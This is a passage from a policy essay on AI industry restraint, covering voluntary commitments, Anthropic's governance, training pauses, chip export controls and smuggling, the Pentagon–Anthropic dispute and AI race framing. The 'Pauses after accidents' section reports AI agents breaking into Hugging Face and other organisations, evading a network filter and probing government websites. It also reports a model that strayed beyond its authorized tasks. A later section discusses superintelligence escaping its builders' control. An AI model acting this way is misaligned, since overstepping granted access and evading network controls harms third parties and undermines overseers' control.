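*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is a closer test of whether companies keep their promises. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023, using only what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish their security measures, so a zero could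 mean that a company had protected its weights without describing how. The low scores therefore show that outsiders can confirm little, and they only suggest that companies are neglecting their commitments.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to write such practices into law. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so such a law can catch a company that lies about its policy but does little to stop a company from openly weakening it.

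### Who can overrule the investors

Shareholders who want a company to move faster can usually vote out its directors, but Anthropic's public shareholders cannot. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

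The structure protects managers who want to slow down but does not require them to, so investor pressure is weaker at Anthropic than at most listed companies. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He expects the trust to act as a good governance body rather than a safety body. Much therefore depends on what the seven founders want, and they also hold shares and would lose money in a slowdown.

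Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to the software company SoftwareSeni, shareholders with 2% of the stock or $2 million worth can sue if they think the board has failed to strike this balance. At the offer price, $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares, so a charity worried about AI could afford enough shares to sue. It would probably lose, because Delaware law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under these provisions unless they own enough shares.

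Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this legal form might lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus appeared and thought the details could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. Demand for the shares was strong enough that any discount is hard to see. Investors who do not mind giving up control may believe the founders will pursue growth anyway.

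Arrangements that let a guardian of a company's mission override its investors have a poor record. A paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, reported by Fortune (2026), found only three companies that had ever adopted one. One arrangement failed, OpenAI's has broken down once, and the third is Anthropic's. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff.

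Staff can push a company towards speed as well as caution. OpenAI's employees were due to sell shares at a high valuation when Altman was dismissed, and his removal put the sale at risk. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee who campaigns for a pause during that time may lower the value of those shares. Researchers can also leave in protest, but this may not slow the industry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how it was handling safety, and started a competitor.

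Mark Zuckerberg also has founder control at Meta, with more than half the votes but less than 15% of the shares, so investors could not easily force him to slow down or stop him from doing so. In September 2026 he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

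### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced a partial training pause the next month, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how it also held back its largest planned training run. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise.

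OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

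| Restraint | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, summer | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | Agents evading network controls and probing government sites | No end date given at the time |
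| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 by the end of November |

The companies acted after failures they had seen themselves, and neither waited for a rival to do the same. Fear of the law may have played a part, since the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was already investigating the industry, but no regulator is known to have ordered a pause. The pauses were short. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest run resumed, and it had a newer model, GPT-6.2, on sale about two months after shelving GPT-6.1. It is unclear whether OpenAI had solved the problem that held back GPT-6.1 or had accepted more risk.

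A developer has its own reasons to contain an agent that breaks into other people's computers, because the developer faces the lawsuits, investigations and repairs. It has much less reason to slow down to reduce a danger it would share with everyone else, which is the hazard externality in Gan's model.

### Slowing down together

The campaign to slow the whole industry began with staff and researchers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. The signatories wanted the means to make a common rule work and did not ask their employers to stop alone.

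On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on safety. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies from competition.

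The companies' commitments stopped short of anything that would weaken their competitive position. Working with outside evaluators delays a company only a little, but slowing down development would set it back against its rivals. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally and thinks it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI.

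Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This could mean that Anthropic would delay an unsafe model whatever its rivals did, and would slow models it considered safe only if the whole industry slowed too. That would make his two statements consistent, but the company would still decide which models count as safe while under pressure from almost $900 billion in commitments.

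The companies had little reason to expect others to follow a pause. Five days after news of OpenAI's broader pause, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though with restricted access at first. The autumn therefore supports the limited conclusion that companies will stop for a few weeks to fix a failure of their own, whatever their rivals do, but have not slowed down for long without a promise that their rivals would too.

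Outside rules might change this. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. Competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race and release unsafe systems as a result, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed, but below 10% if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. They did not expect such measures to bring the risk from dangerous capabilities below 10%. The survey combined races between companies with races between states, so it doesn't show which the experts thought easier to calm.

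AI companies may not be able to arrange a slowdown by themselves even if they all want one. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking US antitrust law. They would probably need the government to permit or impose the arrangement.

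## Chip export controls: how sellers respond to a security rule

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from strengthening China's armed forces. The US imposed these restrictions unilaterally, so a Chinese company that buys a forbidden chip is not defecting, and the Chinese government has no duty to stop the trade. But the sellers are profit-driven companies whose own government says it needs the restrictions, so this is the nearest real test of how such companies behave under a security limit.

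Large companies mostly followed the wording of the rule and sold whatever it still allowed, while intermediaries smuggled chips. The chip designers also pressed the government to relax the rule.

### Chips built to fit the rule

The first rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on an official measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise almost as good for AI work.

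In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, removed the data-exchange threshold, which had proved too easy to game, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. BIS also lowered the processing threshold to 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area, while less dense chips could score up to 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, a less dense chip that scored 2,368. Its score was about 15% of the H100's, but it had more memory, which made it useful for running trained models. Press reports put its price at $12,000 to $15,000, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter ending in April 2025.

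None of this broke the law. A cap on AI training would give developers a similar opportunity. If it counted only the computing power used in the main training run, for instance, a developer could train a smaller model and then use more computing power to improve it.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting out computing time counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware.

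BIS did not write an explicit rule on renting until November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS maintains that renting had been illegal since 2023, although it announced in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such services.

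### From denial to taxed sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed itself in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied it. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in return for licences. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October 2025.

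In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to allow sales of the H200, whose processing score is more than six times the H20's. A BIS rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half of what the company shipped to US customers and that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% import tariff.

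Huang had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The government later made nearly the same argument. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Chinese companies did want the chips. Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million, and BIS approved nearly 880,000, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, which draws on licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026. BIS approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips meant for Alibaba and all 150,000 meant for Tencent, which had been on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025.

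Beijing was less keen on the sales. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the Chinese government was issuing import permits case by case and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

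This weakens the sellers' argument, because the Chinese government was protecting its own chipmakers even when American chips were available. But the controls may have made the government this determined to protect them, so the sellers could still have been right in 2022.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2.2% of its data centre revenue. If the tariff applied to the full price, the US government collected about $600 million. The tariff gave the government a financial interest in sales it had once refused to allow on security grounds. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and did not explain why.

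### The illegal trade

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after October 2023, when the government banned sales to China of the H800, the legal substitute. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS testified to Congress that there was no public evidence of such smuggling before then. By early 2024, industry sources were telling him of large operations to smuggle H100s. Demand for AI chips was also soaring at the time, so the tighter rule may not be the only cause.

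Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model based on press reports and other public data. One of its checks used online advertisements by Chinese resellers, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

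The research group Epoch AI instead added up allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025, these chips came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself. Epoch AI stresses that the true figure could be higher or lower. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and the count leaves out undetected smuggling.

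In March 2026, in one of several large cases that year, the US government charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Any treaty that relies on inspectors counting chips could face similar deception. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

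In August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. The prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) called this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

In October US prosecutors charged the owner of a small California computer company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes false papers that listed the buyers as customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports could go without a licence. In one order, 27 servers with H100 chips cost about $7.6 million in total. If each server held the usual eight chips, that is about $35,000 a chip, including its share of the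 server. At that price, the 140,000 chips in CNAS's median estimate would have cost about $4.9 billion.

### Investigations that went nowhere

Sellers may also have influenced how strictly the government enforced the rule. In December 2026 CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cited four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm, who said that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips had almost stopped the year before. One of them said that officials had "macheted down" 50 or 60 cases after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Investigators became so frustrated that they began passing leads to the FBI. A spokesman for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called any allegation that he interfered "completely false".

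The anonymous sources told CBS that the Commerce Department had added no company to its trade blacklist for 18 months, the longest gap in over a decade. They may have grudges, but other evidence supports their account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, according to ABC Color's *El Secretario de Comercio de EEUU no detuvo la venta de chips* (2026). Commerce added it in November, after Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public and lawmakers demanded action. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The same month, BIS released the rule on renting, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written, according to BIS's own press release (BIS, 2026).

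Export licensing was under pressure too. Kessler pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. One approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address where The New York Times found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. New Matrix's owners had ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions.

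### Which response cost the control most

Legal sales and rentals probably gave China more computing power than smuggling did. Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in its financial year to January 2025, more than three times the estimated cost of the smuggled chips. But H20s were much less powerful than H100s. If all of that revenue had come from H20s at $12,000 each, Chinese customers would have received about 1.4 million chips, with the combined processing score of about 210,000 H100s. CNAS's range for the number of smuggled chips extends well above 210,000.

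Rentals are probably the deciding factor. At the price in the California case, Megaspeed's contracts alone would cover about 380,000 H100s. The real number is probably lower because newer chips cost more, and it is unclear how much of the capacity Chinese customers used. US prosecutors are also investigating whether some of Megaspeed's hardware went to China illegally. Huang told senators he did not believe it had.

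Lobbying could have weakened the control far more. The 880,000 chips that BIS approved would have about three times the computing power of all the chips in Epoch AI's count combined, if most were H200s or comparable AMD models. China's import policy kept most of them out. If CBS's sources are right, pressure from Nvidia also made smuggling safer.

### Why large firms complied at all

Nvidia had little to gain by breaking the law. Its revenue in the quarter ending in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, and it had more orders for its newest chips than it could fill, so it could sell other customers the chips it could not sell in China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the next year. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the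 backlog, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

A large listed company also has a lot to lose. Super Micro's shares fell 20% after the March charges, even though prosecutors had not charged the company itself. The California company is a small trader, and the scheme may have been most of its business. It allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in 2024 as part of the scheme. Its owner could face more than 20 years in prison, but how much that deters people depends on their chance of being caught.

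Nvidia also had a legal reason not to look too closely, because an exporter's liability depends heavily on what it knows. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that smuggling happened among its customers' customers. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "wilful blindness" after hearing him testify in private, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

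The November rule makes it harder for exporters to plead ignorance. BIS expects them to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. They must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. Nvidia can probably afford to turn away customers who refuse while chips are scarce. If supply caught up with demand, both those customers and the Chinese market would be worth more to it.

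## AI companies and the national-security argument

Nvidia argued that selling chips to China would help keep the United States ahead. Frontier developers have used the same fear of falling behind to seek lighter rules, public investment and military customers. One of them, Anthropic, then fell out with the military over how the military could use its models.

### From pledges to contracts

The leading developers at first publicly presented advanced AI as a project to benefit humanity. Werner's essay in the magazine Palladium, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), traces how they and their investors began to describe it as a race over the next two years. Her main example is a newspaper article in which Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of what China would do if it took the lead in AI, and called for large public-private investment in data centres and power.

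AI companies also loosened their rules on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. In November Meta opened Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, to US defence agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, while its terms still barred other users from military work. Meta said it wanted to support "the safety, security and economic prosperity of America". Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model, so Meta may also have been responding to criticism that releasing its models openly helped China.

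In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, explained that a global competition was under way and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Like Anthropic's pledge to pause, this was a promise the company had made on its own and abandoned under competitive pressure.

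The next month OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas about AI policy. It warned that America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers have such data and American ones do not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

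By July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 3% of the company's sales at their 2025 rate and 0.15% at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The companies probably valued the contracts more for the standing with the government than for the money.

### The customer Anthropic refused

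In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's model, Claude, on a new internal platform. It asked the company to drop every usage limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic already let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It agreed to give up most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible.

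On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for securing supplies essential to national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

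Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic, so it could have stopped Anthropic from running its models.

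Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. A company suing the government has reason to overestimate its losses, but the government offered no evidence against the figure. New public users may have offset some of the loss. Harris and Cho (2026), in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, report a surge in public adoption of Claude after the dispute.

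This is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a restraint against its own government's wishes. But the restraint covered only two uses and did not slow the development of any model. The Pentagon could also still get AI from other companies. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms with eight companies, including Google and xAI, for classified work. Anthropic's rivals could take over its military business, just as they could overtake a company that paused alone.

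### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon based its designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued twice, in California and in Washington. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

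| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law covering the Pentagon's national-security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No, it is enough that it could manipulate the product |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon had installed it | Yes, because it trains the models and could supply updates |
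| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Result | Designation and ban on dealings with contractors unlawful | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

Judge Lin found the Pentagon's fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, after the formal designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials also kept discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software.

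The appeals judges deferred more to the government, partly because the United States was at war with Iran. They pointed out that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at a federal agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later fixed that problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

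On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. If it refuses, companies that use Claude in government work may have to report that use and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

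The Pentagon can object to Anthropic's terms without calling the company a saboteur. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael complained on television that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Those exclusions are broader than the two limits described in the court record. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer objects to a supplier embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He wants officials who answer to voters to decide how the country fights.

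Critics of the designation worry about its effect on other developers. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The Pentagon could have answered Thayer's objection by buying from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. The designation went further and also affected the Pentagon's contractors.

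### Pretext or honest warning

Critics think the companies talk about China mainly to avoid regulation. Werner suggests that the companies want to stay free of restrictions for as long as possible, to gain an advantage over domestic competitors or to profit from geopolitical conflict. She observes that warning about China is almost the only way to win support from both US parties for large public spending.

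*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules in order to lead in AI. The essay argues that such a lead does not last, citing figures that show the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that permanently gave up its safeguards would gain an advantage for only months.

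Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain why leads in AI are so short. Rivals copy published methods, hire each other's researchers and train their models on the outputs of better ones. They also learn from seeing that something is possible. OpenAI did not disclose how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. When the leader moves faster, its followers therefore do too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted decades, because these technologies depend on factories and experience that are hard to copy.

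A company can profit from an argument and still believe it. Werner herself finds that the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. What each company asked for is more useful evidence. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws and access to copyrighted data, and Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for tighter chip controls, which mainly hurt its Chinese competitors, but also for government testing of models for security risks, which would have applied to its own models. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

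Companies have therefore used the security argument to support opposite policies, usually the ones that suited them. This is good evidence that they choose convenient remedies, but it does not show that they invented the danger. The government's behaviour suggests that the models matter militarily. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC, the US military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed. The administration had called Anthropic untrustworthy, so it had little reason to use the company's model in a war unless the model was valuable.

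*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made the fullest case that the threat is real. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied training data to developers and worked for the Pentagon. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could dominate the others, and that its rivals would sabotage the project to prevent this, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

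The recommendations in *Superintelligence Strategy* differ from what most companies request, so taking the threat seriously need not lead to deregulation. The paper advises against a crash programme to build superintelligence first, since that would invite sabotage. It says governments should make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, track advanced chips, and protect the files that contain trained models. It also recommends that the United States make more of its own chips and drones, which would benefit defence suppliers.

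### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, three dangers follow.

1. If China expected the United States to win, it would expect to be at America's mercy, and might attack before the system was ready. The same would be true of the United States if China were winning.
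2. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces might also defeat the people who built it, if they failed to control it. A country in a hurry would have less time to learn how.
3. Whoever controlled such a system inside the winning country could ignore its courts, legislature and voters. A democracy that raced to protect its way of life could lose it by winning.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust problem like Oye's Stag Hunt, because each would prefer stopping together to winning. Roussel and colleagues' model gives the same result when governments think a loss of control would be bad enough.

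The argument is strongest against people who promise total victory, and weaker if AI brings a large but limited military gain, such as better intelligence, faster planning and more effective cyberattacks. A rival would probably not start a war over that, and the winner's army could not use it to overthrow its own government, so a state might reasonably want to stay ahead. But a limited gain is also a weaker reason to give up safety rules. Anyone who argues for both urgency and deregulation has to claim that the stakes are enormous, and in that case the three dangers apply again.

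Describing AI development as a race may also push the rival to compete harder. Arbel and Tokson call this framing a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it, since each side's investment looks like a threat to the other. Werner argues that China hears the companies' warnings too. She cites the $47.5 billion fund that China announced for its chip industry in 2024, but this was its third such fund in a decade, and American export controls are a more likely cause than Altman's writing.

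### How governments adopted the argument

The Trump administration made it official policy to treat AI as a race. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", named "dominance in this global race" as the main goal and called for removing red tape. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In an order on military AI, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems not doing what people intend.

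The events of autumn 2026 did not change this much. On 26 September, a day after the White House announced its AI dialogue with China, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Three days later, when six companies signed the White House Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue with China, was still defending the American laboratories' lead in November. If he means this, he could accept only a limit that preserved the lead, and China would have little reason to agree to one. He and Trump did support the Shenzhen understanding on military operations, but it would not slow American companies down.

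### Protection and command

A government that regards its AI companies as a defence against a rival has a reason not to punish them. In the earlier invented example, a fine above 500 million dollars was enough to deter a company from cheating. If the company thought there was an even chance that the government would waive the fine to protect a strategic company, the fine would have to exceed a billion dollars. If CBS's sources are right, the stalled investigations into smuggled Nvidia chips show how this might work in practice.

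The protection is not automatic. The administration was using Anthropic's models in a war, yet it treated the company more harshly than any other American developer for keeping limits rather than breaking any. A developer can reasonably infer that its standing depends on being useful and cooperative. The Cold War missile makers were in a different position because they had no policy of their own on how the government used their weapons.

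The government also acquired ways to command AI companies. Over three and a half months in 2026, it threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, blacklisted the company and, according to Harris and Cho, reportedly placed export controls on two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls after 18 days. An administration that wanted to enforce an international cap on AI could use similar powers against a company that exceeded the cap, and companies with large government contracts would find it hard to resist.

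A government could use the same powers to make a company help it break the cap. The company's willingness to refuse would then be one of the few obstacles, which might reassure a foreign government somewhat. The appeals court's ruling weakens that reassurance, because it lets the Pentagon exclude a company that refuses, without having to show that the company meant any harm. For its refusal to be effective, the company would also need rivals that refused, or a model good enough that the government could not easily replace it.

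Even a company that wanted to refuse might not know when it should. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude or shut down a model it has already delivered. Anthropic would probably not learn that the armed forces had used Claude in a way that broke the Shenzhen understanding unless someone in the government told it.

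## Chinese AI developers between market and state

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and sue when it retaliated, but a Chinese developer that refused its government could not expect an independent hearing, because the Communist Party supervises the courts. Most Chinese AI companies are private businesses that compete hard for customers, although foreign critics often conclude that they are arms of the state. The party and government still have several ways to steer them.

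### Who owns them and who pays them

| Developer | Ownership | Main income | State as investor or customer |
|---|---|---|---|
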